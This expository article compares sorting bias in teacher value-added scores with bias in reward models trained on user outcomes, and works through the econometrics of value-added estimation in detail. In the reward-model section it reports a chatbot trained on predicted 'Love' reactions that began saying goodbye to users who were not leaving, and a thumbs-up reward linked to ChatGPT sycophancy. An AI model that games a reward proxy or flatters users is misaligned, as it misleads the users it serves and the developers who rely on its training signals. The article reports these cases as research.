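# Sorting bias in teacher value-added scores and in reward models trained on user outcomes

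## Two scores that credit one party with another's results

A value-added score estimates how much a teacher raises students' test scores, after adjusting for what the school's records show about those students. Many American states and school districts adopted these scores in the 2010s to help decide which teachers to pay more, keep or dismiss. A reward model is software that developers use to train chatbots such as ChatGPT. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, and training makes the chatbot more likely to produce responses with high numbers.

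Teacher value-added scores and reward models trained on what happens to users after they read a response share a weakness. The scores are meant to measure the teacher or the response, but they are based on the results of students or users. Students differ in how fast they learn, users differ in skill and persistence, and neither group is matched with teachers or responses at random. A teacher who gets the fast learners can look like a good teacher, and a response that mostly goes to capable users can look like a good response. Economists have debated this problem in teacher scores since the late 2000s and have developed tests for it, some of which may be useful for chatbots too.

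### Value-added scores and what districts did with them

The term "value added" comes from the economics of production, where it means the amount by which an article gains in value at each stage of its making. Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff (2015), in their research review *Value-Added Modeling*, explain that the school version takes what a student had learned by the end of last year as given and estimates what this year's teacher added. *Value-Added Modeling for Teacher Effectiveness*, a 2012 Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, distinguishes the score, which is a statistic, from the effectiveness it estimates, which is what goes on in the classroom. The score is also relative. Districts usually compute it against their own average teacher, so high scores in two districts need not mean the same thing. Nor does the score show why a teacher does well or badly.

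Ranking teachers by class average would be unfair, though much simpler. Suppose one class arrives with an average of 70 points and scores 75 on the spring test, while another arrives with 40 and scores 50. The second class made twice the gain (the change in a student's test score over one school year), but the ranking would reward the first teacher for work that parents and earlier teachers had done. Value-added scores therefore adjust for prior scores (the test scores from the year before), and often for poverty, disability and language as well.

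Districts wanted such a measure because they learned very little from the old ones. *The Lasting Benefits of Tougher Tenure Rules* (Taylor, 2026) describes a system in which pay depended on education and years of service, and occasional evaluations rated virtually every teacher as good or great. In 2009 the federal government changed the incentives with Race to the Top, a grant program that started with $4.35 billion and whose rules called for evaluations based "in significant part" on student growth. No federal program prescribed value-added modeling, as the Congressional Research Service points out, but the method had a reputation for being more objective than the alternatives.

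The number of states requiring student-growth data in teacher evaluations rose from 15 in 2009 to 43 by 2015, according to Education Week (2019). Student growth is a wider category than value-added, so not all of these states used the full statistical model. Education Week (2015) reported that teachers rated "ineffective" were eligible for dismissal in 28 states. According to a 2015 survey by the Tennessee Comptroller, value-added counted for 50% of the evaluation in Florida, 42.5% in Ohio, 35% in the District of Columbia and about 17% in North Carolina.

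Washington, D.C. launched a teacher evaluation system named IMPACT in the 2009–10 school year. According to Education Next, the district was among the first in the country to tie individual evaluations to decisions about pay and retention. The district's technical report for 2011–12 describes performance pay for teachers with the top rating. When the schools chancellor fired teachers based on these measures, The Hechinger Report published an early form of the objection that schools may assign students to classrooms in ways that violate the model's assumptions. Economists still debate this objection.

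The policy's results have been uneven. Wyckoff (2026), in *Why Does Education Policy so Frequently Disappoint?*, finds meaningful gains in achievement in Cincinnati, Dallas, Chicago and Washington, but little or no gain from 44 state systems. Taylor's study is more favorable to Tennessee, where new teachers who had to earn tenure through their ratings improved by 4.7% of a standard deviation of student test scores beyond the usual growth of early-career teachers. But the study measures improvement with value-added scores, so its finding also depends on those scores being sound. The number of states requiring student growth had fallen to 34 by 2019, and the National Council on Teacher Quality (NCTQ), a group that favors rigorous evaluation, lists 21 states that do not require it.

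### Reward models built on preferences and on outcomes

A language model fresh from its initial training continues text, and needs further training before it reliably gives the answers people want. Developers commonly use a reward model for this, and the standard way to build one is from preferences. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

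$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the two responses, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the scores means even odds, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. The predictions depend only on this gap, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt would not change them. This is why the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the zero level as arbitrary for each prompt.

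This subtraction removes whatever affects the annotator's ratings of both responses equally, such as a generous mood, but not the annotator's taste. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like them that way. If the people who write the prompts also judge the answers, a reward model may learn a preference for jargon that most users do not share.

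An outcome-trained reward model works from different data. It uses a prompt and a response to predict what later happened to the user, and developers use that prediction as a training reward. Each example has one response, one user and one result, with no second response for comparison. If the user would have succeeded anyway, the success still counts in the response's favor.

Published examples come from large consumer products. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained such a model at Meta to predict "Love" reactions, the heart emoji users can attach to a chatbot's message. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so they raised the share to 10% in a training dataset of a million examples. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, used both preference models trained on annotators' choices and classifiers trained on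 user behavior for Meta's social chat characters. One of the classifiers predicts whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes. OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to a ChatGPT update in April 2025, and later named it among the changes that may together have made the model sycophantic.

These outcomes are among the most immediate. A developer could in principle use later, more important ones, such as whether the code ran or whether a student passed the exam. Han and colleagues mention whether users return the next day as a possible signal, but warn that very long-term signals are much harder to model.

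The next step is to optimize the chatbot against the reward model. Han and colleagues had the chatbot write four candidate responses to a prompt, scored them with the reward models, and updated the chatbot toward the selected response, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. They did this for about 10,000 steps. They combined the prediction of hearts with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for the hearts prediction.

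They then assigned real users at random to the three versions. Hearts rose by 9.7% at the moderate weight and by 28% at the higher one. Because the assignment was random, these increases can be attributed to the chatbot's responses, despite the reward model's flaws. But in the higher-weight version the average helpfulness score fell by 16%, and the chatbot began saying goodbye to people who were not leaving. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation that went well, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model credited the word with part of what was presumably the effect of the good conversation.

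Nie and colleagues ran into enough problems of this kind that they used their behavior classifiers only as additional scores for ranking candidate responses when assembling training data, rather than optimizing against them directly.

### One equation for both

The structure that teachers and responses have in common fits on one line. The outcome is the effect of the teacher or response, plus what the student or user brings, plus noise:

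$$Y_{ij} = \theta_j + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

In a school, $i$ is a student and $j$ a teacher. In a chat log, $i$ is a user and $j$ a response. The score should recover $\theta_j$, but the data contain only the sum $Y_{ij}$. Averaging over everyone who had teacher $j$ gives

$$\bar{Y}_j = \theta_j + \bar{b}_j + \bar{\varepsilon}_j$$

and the trouble lies in the middle term. With more and more students the noise averages out. If chance alone decides who gets which teacher, $\bar{b}_j$ also settles at the same value for every teacher and stops mattering for comparisons. Sorting is the case in which chance does not decide: a nonrandom matching of students to teachers, or of users to AI responses. In the equation it appears as a correlation between the first two terms, as when stronger students go to better teachers, or weaker ones do. (Strictly, a particular teacher's average is already off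 whenever that teacher's students are unusual, even if the pattern cancels across the district as a whole.) More data of the same kind does not help, since it only makes the wrong answer more precise.

Suppose experienced programmers complete 80% of their tasks and beginners complete 40%, whatever answer a coding assistant gives them. If 90% of terse answers go to experienced programmers and 90% of long answers go to beginners, then in the logs, success will follow 76% of the terse answers and 44% of the long ones. That is a gap of 32 percentage points, even though the style of the answer has no effect on success.

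Koedel and colleagues cite several studies that found students are not assigned to teachers at random, even within the same school. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) comes closest to describing this problem for language models. It studies users choosing between models. In one of its examples, a difficult code repository may affect both which assistant a developer uses and whether the resulting patch works. A raw comparison of the logs therefore mixes different groups of users.

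The correspondence runs as follows.

| | Schools | Logged AI conversations |
|---|---|---|
| What the score should measure | The teacher | The response |
| Whose results supply the data | The student | The user |
| Evidence of what that person brings | The student's prior score | The user's earlier outcomes |
| What does the matching | The principal's assignment of students to classes | The process that matches responses to users, such as a user's choice of model |

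All of this is an argument by analogy, so each row must hold up when tested before any lesson from schools can apply to chatbots. The analogy is already imperfect, because a teacher has a whole class every year, whereas many responses occur only once and a reward model must generalize from similar texts. The equation also assumes that a teacher has the same effect on every student, but a response may suit one reader and not another, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example of medical experts shows.

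Both scores adjust for some differences among students or users. A value-added model controls for students' prior test scores, and a reward model reads the prompt, which often reveals a good deal about the person who wrote it. The dispute is about whether there is sorting that these controls miss, and whether it distorts the scores enough to matter.

Rothstein (2008), in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production*, pressed the question of missed sorting by checking whether next year's teacher appears to affect this year's learning, which no teacher can do. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, tried to measure the distortion, using changes in school staff. (Rockoff is also a co-author of the 2015 review, which is therefore not quite a neutral referee.)

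Teachers' scores can be roughly right even when the data miss some of the sorting. For example, a principal may separate two children who quarrel, and no dataset will record why. If quarrels are unrelated to how much children learn, separating the children won't bias any teacher's score. Koedel and colleagues point out that, in general, bias is smaller when sorting is limited or when the available controls are good proxies for whatever drives the sorting.

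How much distortion is acceptable depends on how people use the score. A researcher who averages over thousands of teachers can accept errors that would be intolerable to a teacher who loses a job over them. Even less distortion is probably acceptable in a reward model, because training searches for responses that score well and, over thousands of steps, can turn a small error, like the one about farewells, into consistent behavior.

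## How a value-added score is computed

Chetty and colleagues use a method close to the ones school districts use, but theirs also allows for teachers who get better or worse over time. They first adjust each student's score for what the records show about the student. Then they average the adjusted scores by class and predict a teacher's effect in one year from her class averages in other years. Their data come from a large American urban district, where students in grades 3 to 8 took about 18 million math and English tests between 1989 and 2009. The tests changed over time, so the researchers rescaled each one to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within its grade and year.

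### From test scores to class averages

The adjustment starts with a regression:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_j + \beta X_{it} + \text{error}$$

Here $Y_{it}$ is student $i$'s score in year $t$, $X_{it}$ is a list of controls, $\beta$ measures how much each control matters, and $\alpha_j$ is a separate constant for each teacher. The most important controls are the student's prior scores in math and English, which enter as cubic polynomials so that their relationship to the current score can curve. The controls also include age, gender, ethnicity, absences, suspensions, special education, limited English and grade repetition, along with class size and the class and school averages of these traits.

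Because of the constant $\alpha_j$, the regression estimates $\beta$ by comparing students who had the same teacher. Suppose that among one teacher's students, an extra point on last year's test goes with an extra 0.7 points this year (the numbers are invented). If students with high prior scores also tend to get better teachers, the figure across the whole district might be 0.8, because it includes some of the better teaching. Subtracting 0.8 for every point would take away part of the good teachers' effect. Chetty and colleagues therefore use the within-teacher figure, and subtract only the part that the controls predict:

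$$A_{it} = Y_{it} - \beta X_{it}$$

The result, $A_{it}$, is the student's residual. It still contains the teacher's effect because $\alpha_j$ is not subtracted. The precaution of including teacher constants made little difference in this district, where the final scores computed without them had a correlation of 0.98 with the original ones.

Averaging the residuals over a class gives

$$\bar{A}_{jt} = \theta_{jt} + c_{jt} + \bar{e}_{jt}$$

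where $\theta_{jt}$ is the teacher's effect in that year, $c_{jt}$ is a shock to the whole class, such as a jackhammer outside the window on test day, and $\bar{e}_{jt}$ is the average of everything else about the students that the controls miss, including luck. A larger class averages out individual luck, but the jackhammer disturbs thirty students as much as ten.

Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues showed that class averages can be misleading by using common value-added models to estimate teachers' "effects" on the height of students in New York City. The estimates varied between teachers nearly as much as those for math and reading. Teachers don't make children taller, so the variation must come from sorting or chance differences between classrooms. The researchers found no sorting on students' earlier height, though they could not rule out sorting on traits missing from the data. A model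 needs data from more than one class per teacher to separate the teacher's effect from these chance differences.

### Predicting one year from the others

The score for year $t$ is a weighted sum of the teacher's class averages in other years:

$$\hat{\theta}_{jt} = \sum_{s \neq t} \psi_s \bar{A}_{js}$$

The weights $\psi_s$ minimize the squared errors, across all teachers, in predicting the class average in year $t$. To compute a score for 1995, Chetty and colleagues use every available year except 1995, including later ones. A district deciding on bonuses in 1995 could use only the earlier years.

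Researchers compute a teacher's score for a given year from her classes in other years, so that they can check the score against what her students achieved in that year. Suppose teachers had no effect, and one class happened to do well in 1995. If that class counted toward its teacher's score, its luck would raise both the score and the outcome, and the score would appear to predict the outcome. Leaving out the year removes this spurious agreement. This method does not help if the teacher gets unusually strong students every year, because then her other classes are unusually strong too.

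A teacher's classes resemble each other more when they are close together in time. In elementary math, the correlation between a teacher's class averages is 0.43 for classes one year apart, 0.33 at three years and 0.25 at seven, after which it stays roughly level. Chetty and colleagues conclude that teacher quality has a permanent part and a part that changes, perhaps with teaching assignments, curriculum or skill. They call this change drift. Their model assumes that the correlation depends only on the number of years between two classes, so a three-year gap implies the same correlation in 1992 as in 2005. Many earlier models instead treated a teacher's quality as fixed and gave all her classes equal weight.

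The published correlations are enough to work out the weights in a simple case. Take an elementary math teacher with two earlier classes of equal size, one from last year and one from the year before. The correlations with this year's class are 0.434 and 0.382, and the two earlier classes have a correlation of 0.434 with each other. The best weights solve

$$\psi_1 + 0.434\,\psi_2 = 0.434, \qquad 0.434\,\psi_1 + \psi_2 = 0.382$$

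which gives about 0.33 for last year's class and 0.24 for the older one. If both classes did 0.20 better than their controls predicted, the teacher's score is $0.33 \times 0.20 + 0.24 \times 0.20$, or about 0.11.

### Shrinkage and reliability

That teacher's classes did 0.20 better than predicted in both years, but her score is only 0.11 because of shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate toward the average teacher's effect in proportion to the estimate's unreliability. The average effect is 0 by construction. Some teachers with very good class averages were lucky rather than good, so the best estimate of any one such teacher's effect is closer to 0 than her class average is.

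The formula is easiest to read when quality does not drift. For a teacher with $m$ classes of $n$ students each, it is

$$\hat{\theta}_j = \bar{A}_j \times \frac{\sigma^2_\theta}{\sigma^2_\theta + \left(\sigma^2_c + \sigma^2_e / n\right)/m}$$

Here $\bar{A}_j$ is the average over all her classes, $\sigma^2_\theta$ is the variance of true teacher effects, $\sigma^2_c$ is the variance of class shocks, and $\sigma^2_e$ is the variance of individual residuals within a class. The fraction is the reliability of the average, which is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between teachers.

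Suppose $\sigma^2_\theta = 0.02$, $\sigma^2_c = 0.01$, $\sigma^2_e = 0.25$ and $n = 25$, all invented for the example. The noise in one class average is then $0.01 + 0.25/25 = 0.02$, as large as the variance of teacher effects, and the reliability of a single class is 0.5. For a teacher whose classes average 0.30 above prediction, the score depends on how many classes there are:

| Classes observed | Reliability | Score |
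|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.27 |

Adding students to a class raises a score's reliability less than adding classes does. A score based on one class of 100 students has a reliability of 0.62, compared with 0.80 for four classes of 25, because all 100 students share the same class shock. Because of shrinkage, a teacher with one year of data rarely gets an extreme score, however good or bad she is.

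Shrinkage corrects for chance but not for sorting, so a score can be highly reliable and still measure more than teaching. Chetty and colleagues describe their estimator as the best linear prediction of how a teacher's future students will score if the school assigns them in its usual way. Part of that prediction may reflect which students the teacher is usually assigned.

### How much teachers differ

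When the model allows for drift, one class predicts the next year with a measured reliability of 0.43 in elementary math and 0.31 in elementary English. A single math class that scores 0.30 above its prediction therefore raises the forecast for next year by about 0.13.

Chetty and colleagues estimate that the standard deviation of true teacher effects in elementary school is about 0.16 in math and 0.12 in English. If scores follow a bell curve, a math teacher one standard deviation above average would move a student from the middle of the distribution to about the 56th percentile in a year. Teachers account for about a tenth of the variance in math scores that remains after the controls. These figures, like the reliabilities, measure teaching alone only if sorting doesn't contribute to them.

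The elementary figures are partly extrapolated. Most elementary teachers have one class a year, so the economists couldn't separate a class shock from a change in the teacher that year. Instead, they measured how similar a teacher's classes were one to seven years apart and extended the curve back to a gap of zero. Without this step, they can say only that the standard deviations are at least 0.149 in math and 0.113 in English, which is not much lower than the extrapolated figures. In middle school, where teachers have several classes a year, they measured the standard deviations directly and found 0.134 in math and 0.098 in English. As a check, they also extrapolated the middle school figures and got the same answer in math, but only 0.079 in English.

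The scores themselves vary less than the true effects, with a standard deviation of 0.116 in elementary math, because of shrinkage.

### Using the scores in later regressions

Researchers often want to know whether teachers who raise test scores also raise later outcomes, such as college attendance or earnings. They can regress the later outcome on the teacher's score, but noise in the score flattens the fitted line because it spreads teachers out along the horizontal axis without changing their students' outcomes. If the raw class averages have a reliability of 0.5, the estimated slope is half the true one. Shrinking every average by half halves the horizontal spread and restores the true slope.

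In practice, teachers differ in how many students they have and how noisy their data are, so each teacher's average needs its own degree of shrinkage. Xie (2025), in *Automatic Inference for Value-Added Regressions*, proves that the shortcut still works if each teacher's weight reflects the noise in her own data. In large samples, the estimated slope is as accurate as if the researcher knew every teacher's true effect, and the ordinary standard errors are correct. Tens of students per teacher are enough for this to hold in a sample of thousands of teachers.

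One of Xie's simulations had the equivalent of 1,000 teachers with 20 students each. The 95% confidence interval contained the true slope 93% of the time with individually shrunken scores, 91% of the time with one common weight for everyone, and never with raw averages.

The proof assumes, among other things, that the amount of noise in a teacher's data is unrelated to her true effect. Chen, Gu and Kwon (2025) argue in *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct the measurement error in regression* that conditions of this kind are stronger than researchers realize. Among teachers of equal true quality, the amount of noise must also be unrelated to the later outcome. This condition could fail for new teachers, for example. They have taught few classes, so their scores are noisy and shrink a lot, and their inexperience may affect students in ways that tests don't capture.

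Chen and colleagues prefer an older correction, which uses the raw averages and removes the noise from the denominator of the slope:

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{outcome}, \text{raw average})}{\text{Var}(\text{raw average}) - \text{average noise variance}}$$

It needs no assumption about how noise relates to quality or outcomes. In one simulation based on data about economic mobility in American neighborhoods, the shortcut's mean squared error was about 78 times that of the older correction. But in a reanalysis of a study of teacher value-added and pay in a low-income country, the two methods gave similar results.

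The two papers are compatible, since Xie's result holds under assumptions that Chen and colleagues doubt are usually met. The older correction looks like the safer default because it remains valid when those assumptions fail. But neither method removes sorting from the class averages.

### What simpler models assume about class assignment

The models Rothstein tests in the 2010 version of his article have fewer controls, so each one's assumptions about how principals fill classes are easier to see. Each model includes a classroom indicator, which equals 1 for students in a given class and 0 for everyone else. Its coefficient, $\theta_c$ below, is the estimated effect of that class and its teacher.

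A hypothetical student's knowledge grows by 10 points a year, from 100 at the end of third grade to 110 at the end of fourth and 120 at the end of fifth. She is ill on the day of the fourth-grade test and scores 104. Her measured gains are therefore 4 points in fourth grade and 16 in fifth.

The gain model regresses the gain on classroom indicators alone:

$$Y_{it} - Y_{i,t-1} = \theta_c + \text{error}$$

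This works only if class assignment is unrelated to everything else that affects gains. Putting all the high scorers in one class biases the score unless they would gain as much as other students with the same teacher. They generally would not, because some students scored high last year by luck and others scored low because they were ill. If the principal gives the low scorers to one fifth-grade teacher, their recovery counts toward her score, including 6 of this student's 16 points.

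The prior-score model regresses the score on classroom indicators and the prior score:

$$Y_{it} = \theta_c + \phi\, Y_{i,t-1} + \text{error}$$

The gain model is the special case in which $\phi$ equals 1. Estimates of $\phi$ from the data are usually below 1, so the model allows for some recovery by low scorers. The principal can now sort on prior scores, but among students with the same prior score, assignment must be unrelated to anything else that affects learning. Suppose the principal knows about the illness and puts the student in a class with others who scored below their ability. The model compares them with students whose score of 104 reflected what they knew, and credits the teacher with the difference in later scores. Chetty and colleagues' estimator makes the same kind of assumption about students who match on all of its controls.

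The student-constant model, which economists call a model with student fixed effects, goes back to gains but adds a constant $\mu_i$ for each student's usual gain:

$$Y_{it} - Y_{i,t-1} = \theta_c + \mu_i + \text{error}$$

A value-added model with a student effect, $\mu_i$, compares a student's gain under one teacher with the same student's gains under others. Fast learners can go to particular teachers year after year without biasing the scores, because $\mu_i$ absorbs their speed. The scores can be biased if the principal assigns classes in response to a good or bad year. For example, a student who usually gains 10 points might gain 4 in fourth grade and 16 in fifth. If principals regularly send students who had a bad year to the same fifth-grade teacher, that teacher's estimate rises and the fourth-grade teachers' estimates fall. The model requires strict exogeneity, which means that class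 assignments in every year must be unrelated to the unexplained part of gains in every year. This would hold if the principal had settled all of a student's classes in advance, knowing only her lasting traits.

The prior-score model therefore allows principals to assign students using last year's scores, but not using what they know about how fast a student learns. The student-constant model allows them to use that knowledge but not last year's scores. A principal who uses both violates the assumptions of all three models.

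## How sorting enters the score

How far a school violates the models' assumptions depends on how its principal fills the classes and what she knows about the children.

### How principals fill classes

*Student Sorting and Bias in Value-Added Estimation* (Rothstein, 2009) lists the usual ways students are sorted into classrooms. Some principals group children of similar ability so that the teacher can aim lessons at one level, while others spread strong and weak students evenly. A teacher who is good at teaching reading may get the children who struggle with it. Principals separate children who cause trouble together. A principal may also reward a favored teacher with an easy class and give the troublemakers to a teacher she hopes will leave. Parents lobby for or against particular teachers.

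Sorting does not always bias a teacher's score. In *How do Principals Assign Students to Teachers?*, Dieterle, Guarino and colleagues (2014) distinguish how a school groups students from how it assigns teachers to those groups. If a school groups students by ability but assigns the teachers at random, a teacher's class may lower the score one year and raise it the next. The error persists when the school gives the same teacher the same kind of class every year.

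Dieterle and colleagues looked for both decisions in eight years of math records from a southeastern state. For each grade in each school and year, they checked whether students' prior scores predicted which teacher they got. They did in about 25% of cases in fourth and fifth grade, and in 67% in sixth grade, when many students move to larger schools. Other recorded traits, such as race and poverty, seldom added much once the model included prior scores. In more than half of the sixth-grade cases, teachers whose last class had started the year with high scores tended to get another such class. Classes in Chicago had looked close to random under an earlier method that averages over all schools. Classes in this state also looked close to random under that method, so averaging evidently hides the sorting that some schools do.

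Parents seem to have little influence over how good a teacher their child gets. Chetty and colleagues found that children whose parents earn $10,000 more have teachers who are better by less than 0.001 standard deviations of student test scores. The difference disappears among children with the same prior score. They suggest this is because parents sort mainly by choosing a school, while 85% of the variation in teachers' value-added is between teachers at the same school.

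### Lasting traits and last year's results

Including a constant for each student can correct for sorting on lasting traits, but not for sorting on last year's results. Because of mean reversion, a student who does unusually badly one year, like the student who was ill for her fourth-grade test, tends to do better the next.

Rothstein measured it among about 49,000 North Carolina fifth graders. For each point by which a student's reading gain fell short of the average in fourth grade, the student gained about 0.4 points more than average in fifth. Suppose a principal puts together a class that gained 0.2 standard deviations less than average last year. It will probably gain

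$$0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$$

more than average this year, even if its new teacher is no better than anyone else. A model based on gains attributes the 0.08 to her. In Rothstein's data, teachers' estimated effects in such a model have a standard deviation of 0.15, so the unearned credit is about half of the spread. It would lift an average teacher to roughly the 70th percentile. A colleague who takes over a class that gained 0.2 more than average loses 0.08, and two equally good teachers end up 0.16 apart.

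The rebound is so large mainly because gains are noisy. Rothstein estimates that chance accounts for only 14% of the variance in reading scores, but a gain is the difference between two scores and contains the chance errors of both. Most of what the students know cancels in the subtraction. His figures imply that about three quarters of the variance in fifth-grade gains is noise. (Gains in consecutive years have a correlation of −0.42, and it stays negative after he corrects for noise.)

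Controlling for the prior score reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose two students had the same score at the start of third grade and the same score at the end of fourth, but one scored a point higher at the end of third. That student gained a point less in fourth grade. By Rothstein's estimates, she will still score about 0.25 points higher at the end of fifth, because the older score contains information about her ability that the latest one doesn't. So if the class in the example gained 0.2 less than other classes with the same fourth-grade scores, its new teacher still gets about 0.05 of unearned credit.

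In *Can Value-Added Measures of Teacher Performance Be Trusted?*, Guarino, Reckase and Wooldridge (2014) simulated several plausible ways of grouping students and assigning teachers to them. They found no estimation method that was accurate under all of these kinds of sorting.

### What the records leave out

A researcher can correct for sorting on traits that appear in the data. Rothstein first assumed that principals sort students only on these traits. His fullest model controls for three earlier scores in both reading and math, along with traits such as parents' education and hours of television. Under his assumption, that model gives the right answer, so he used it to measure the errors in simpler models. In the gain model, the variance of the errors was 53% of the variance of the true effects. Controlling for last year's reading score reduced this to 13%, and controlling for three earlier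 reading scores reduced it to 3%.

The assumption is generous, because principals also see grades and hear from teachers and parents. Sorting on such information is called selection on unobservables, which are traits that affect the outcome but are missing from the data. Rothstein could not observe this sorting directly, so he modeled a principal who predicts each student's growth and weighs that prediction against other considerations. He inferred the prediction's weight from the differences in past scores between classes, then varied what the principal knows.

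The table gives the standard deviation of the remaining errors in three of his scenarios. For comparison, the estimated effects have a standard deviation of about 0.10.

| What the principal predicts, and from what | Errors with last year's score controlled | Errors with three earlier scores controlled |
|---|---|---|
| True growth, from the student's true achievement history | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| True growth, from that history and other knowledge that predicts equally well | 0.056 | 0.051 |
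| Measured gains, from past test scores and one other noisy record, such as grades | 0.043 | 0.019 |

A principal who assigns students using precise knowledge of their past achievement adds little bias to value-added scores, since test scores already capture most of that achievement. The bias is larger when the principal knows something about future growth that past achievement doesn't show, or tries to predict the measured gain, including its noise. Rothstein thinks a principal might try to predict measured gains if the state rewarded schools for them. These results come from assumed scenarios, so they show how large the errors could be rather than how large they are. The scenarios in the first and second rows both fit the same test records, so the records can't show which is closer to the truth.

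### Forecast bias and teacher-level bias

Chetty and colleagues define one kind of bias for predictions averaged over many teachers and another for the scores of individual teachers. They credit Rothstein with pointing out the difference to them.

Forecast bias concerns the average. Imagine that a district computes scores from ordinary years and then assigns students to teachers at random for one year. Let $\lambda$ be the average increase in students' results for each one-unit increase in the teacher's score. Forecast bias is

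$$B = 1 - \lambda$$

If teachers who score 0.10 higher raise their students' results by 0.09, then $\lambda$ is 0.9 and forecast bias is 10%. A district that replaced its staff with better-rated teachers would get 90% of the improvement it expected.

Teacher-level bias is the error that remains in a teacher's score however many classes the district observes. Chetty and colleagues define it for the simple case in which teaching quality doesn't change over time. If $\theta_j$ is the true effect of teacher $j$ and $\omega_j$ is the lasting error, her score approaches $\theta_j + \omega_j$ as the number of observed classes grows. The scores are unbiased at the teacher level only if $\omega_j$ is the same for every teacher, so that its variance is zero.

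The two are linked. Under random assignment, a class's results equal $\theta_j$ plus noise that has nothing to do with the teacher's score. The slope of results on scores is therefore

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(\theta,\ \theta + \omega)}{\text{Var}(\theta + \omega)} = \frac{\text{Var}(\theta) + \text{Cov}(\theta,\omega)}{\text{Var}(\theta) + \text{Var}(\omega) + 2\,\text{Cov}(\theta,\omega)}$$

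and subtracting it from one gives

$$B = \frac{\text{Var}(\omega) + \text{Cov}(\theta,\omega)}{\text{Var}(\theta) + \text{Var}(\omega) + 2\,\text{Cov}(\theta,\omega)}$$

Forecast bias is zero when its numerator, $\text{Var}(\omega) + \text{Cov}(\theta,\omega)$, is zero. This happens when there are no teacher-level errors, but also when the errors' negative covariance with true quality exactly offsets their variance.

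Suppose true effects have a standard deviation of 0.15 and errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, so their variances are 0.0225 and 0.0025. If errors are unrelated to quality, forecast bias is 0.0025/0.025, or 10%. If their correlation with quality is minus one third, the covariance is $-\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.15 \times 0.05 = -0.0025$, which cancels the error variance in the numerator and makes forecast bias zero. The errors are as large as before, so a teacher whose true effect is 0.05 may still have a score of 0.10 or 0.

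| Correlation of errors with true effects | Forecast bias | Correlation of scores with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| +1/3 | 17% | 0.96 |
| 0 | 10% | 0.95 |
| −1/3 | 0% | 0.94 |

The last column shows that the scores rank teachers slightly worse when forecast bias is zero than in the other two rows. In those rows, the district could remove part of the error by multiplying every score by the same number. When forecast bias is zero, rescaling doesn't help, so all of the error affects comparisons between teachers. The differences are small, but they show that forecast bias is a poor measure of how fair the scores are to individual teachers.

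### Could the errors cancel?

Chetty and colleagues nevertheless argue that a finding of no forecast bias makes teacher-level bias unlikely. The biases would cancel only if the covariance took one particular value, which they call a "knife-edge" case. They add that researchers must fix the model before seeing the result. Otherwise researchers could multiply the scores by whatever number makes forecast bias zero, and cancellation would no longer be a coincidence.

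A principal who looks after her weaker teachers could produce a negative covariance. She gives them easier classes, meaning classes that will do better than the controls predict, and gives the harder ones to her best teachers. Suppose this offsets one ninth of each teacher's distance from the average. Every score is then eight ninths of the true effect, so real differences between teachers are larger than the scores predict. Forecast bias is −12.5%, so compensation alone does not make it zero.

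Only a second source of error, unrelated to quality, can bring forecast bias back up to zero. With true effects as before, these unrelated errors must have a standard deviation of 0.047. At 0.03, forecast bias is −7%, and at 0.07 it is 12%. No principal has a reason to aim for this balance, and to that extent Chetty and colleagues are right that exact cancellation would be a coincidence.

A study can miss near-cancellation, however, because every estimate of forecast bias has a margin of error. In the example with errors of 0.05, forecast bias stays within five percentage points of zero for any correlation between about −0.19 and −0.45. A study that cannot measure forecast bias more precisely than that would miss all of these cases.

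Principals mostly seem to assign strong students to strong teachers, rather than giving them to weak teachers to even things out. Dieterle and colleagues tested whether teachers with above-average value-added in earlier years got students with above-average prior scores. They found significant matching, in one direction or the other, in about 15% of fourth-grade cases, 16% of fifth-grade cases and 42% of sixth-grade cases. Strong students were matched with strong teachers much more often than with weak ones. The opposite pattern was significant in 7% to 16% of cases, compared with about 5% expected by chance, so some schools probably do give weak teachers stronger students. Some of the apparent matching between strong students and strong teachers may be spurious, because a teacher who regularly gets unearned credit from strong classes will look like a strong teacher.

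Rothstein's comparison of models is a more direct check because it measures the correlation between the errors and the teacher effects in his fullest model. When he controlled only for last year's reading score, the correlation was +0.11, but cancellation would have required about −0.36. In the gain model, it was −0.09, and cancellation would have required −0.73. Both correlations are far from the required values, but they cover only the errors that come from recorded traits. If a principal compensates her teachers by giving them quiet, well-behaved children, these data may not show it.

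Dieterle and colleagues' account of noisy tests suggests one reason for the positive correlation. Noise in last year's test makes the model underestimate how much prior achievement carries over to this year. Suppose 0.8 of every point carries over, but the model estimates 0.7. A class that started 0.5 points above average then gives its teacher 0.05 points of unearned credit. If better teachers tend to get such classes, errors and quality rise together, which adds to forecast bias rather than hiding it.

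How strongly better students go to better teachers depends on whether the comparison is between students, classes or schools. Chetty and colleagues found that a student who scored one point higher last year got a teacher only 0.012 better. Deeb (2021), in *A Framework for Using Value-Added in Regressions*, found almost the same figure, 0.010, among 388,000 third graders in North Carolina. The figure rose to 0.056 when he compared classes by their average prior score, and was 0.041 when he used the average for everyone tested in a school that year. He concludes that sorting happens among groups rather than individuals.

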